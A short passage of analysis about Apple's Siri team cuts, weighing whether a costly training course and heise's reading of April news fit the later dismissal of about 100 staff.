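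The cost of the course makes it unlikely that Apple already planned to dismiss these people. In the earlier example of a three-week course, Apple recovered the lost work by 19 August, the day before news of the Siri cuts began to come out, so it would have paid for the training and given up the gain just as it began. More plausibly, Apple hoped to move some of them to newer work and later decided that it needed fewer of them, or different managers chose the two groups for different reasons.

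The cuts also count against heise's reading of the April news, which was that Apple wanted only about 60 core developers after the course. If the core team had 260 members, 160 would remain even if all 100 lost jobs came from it.
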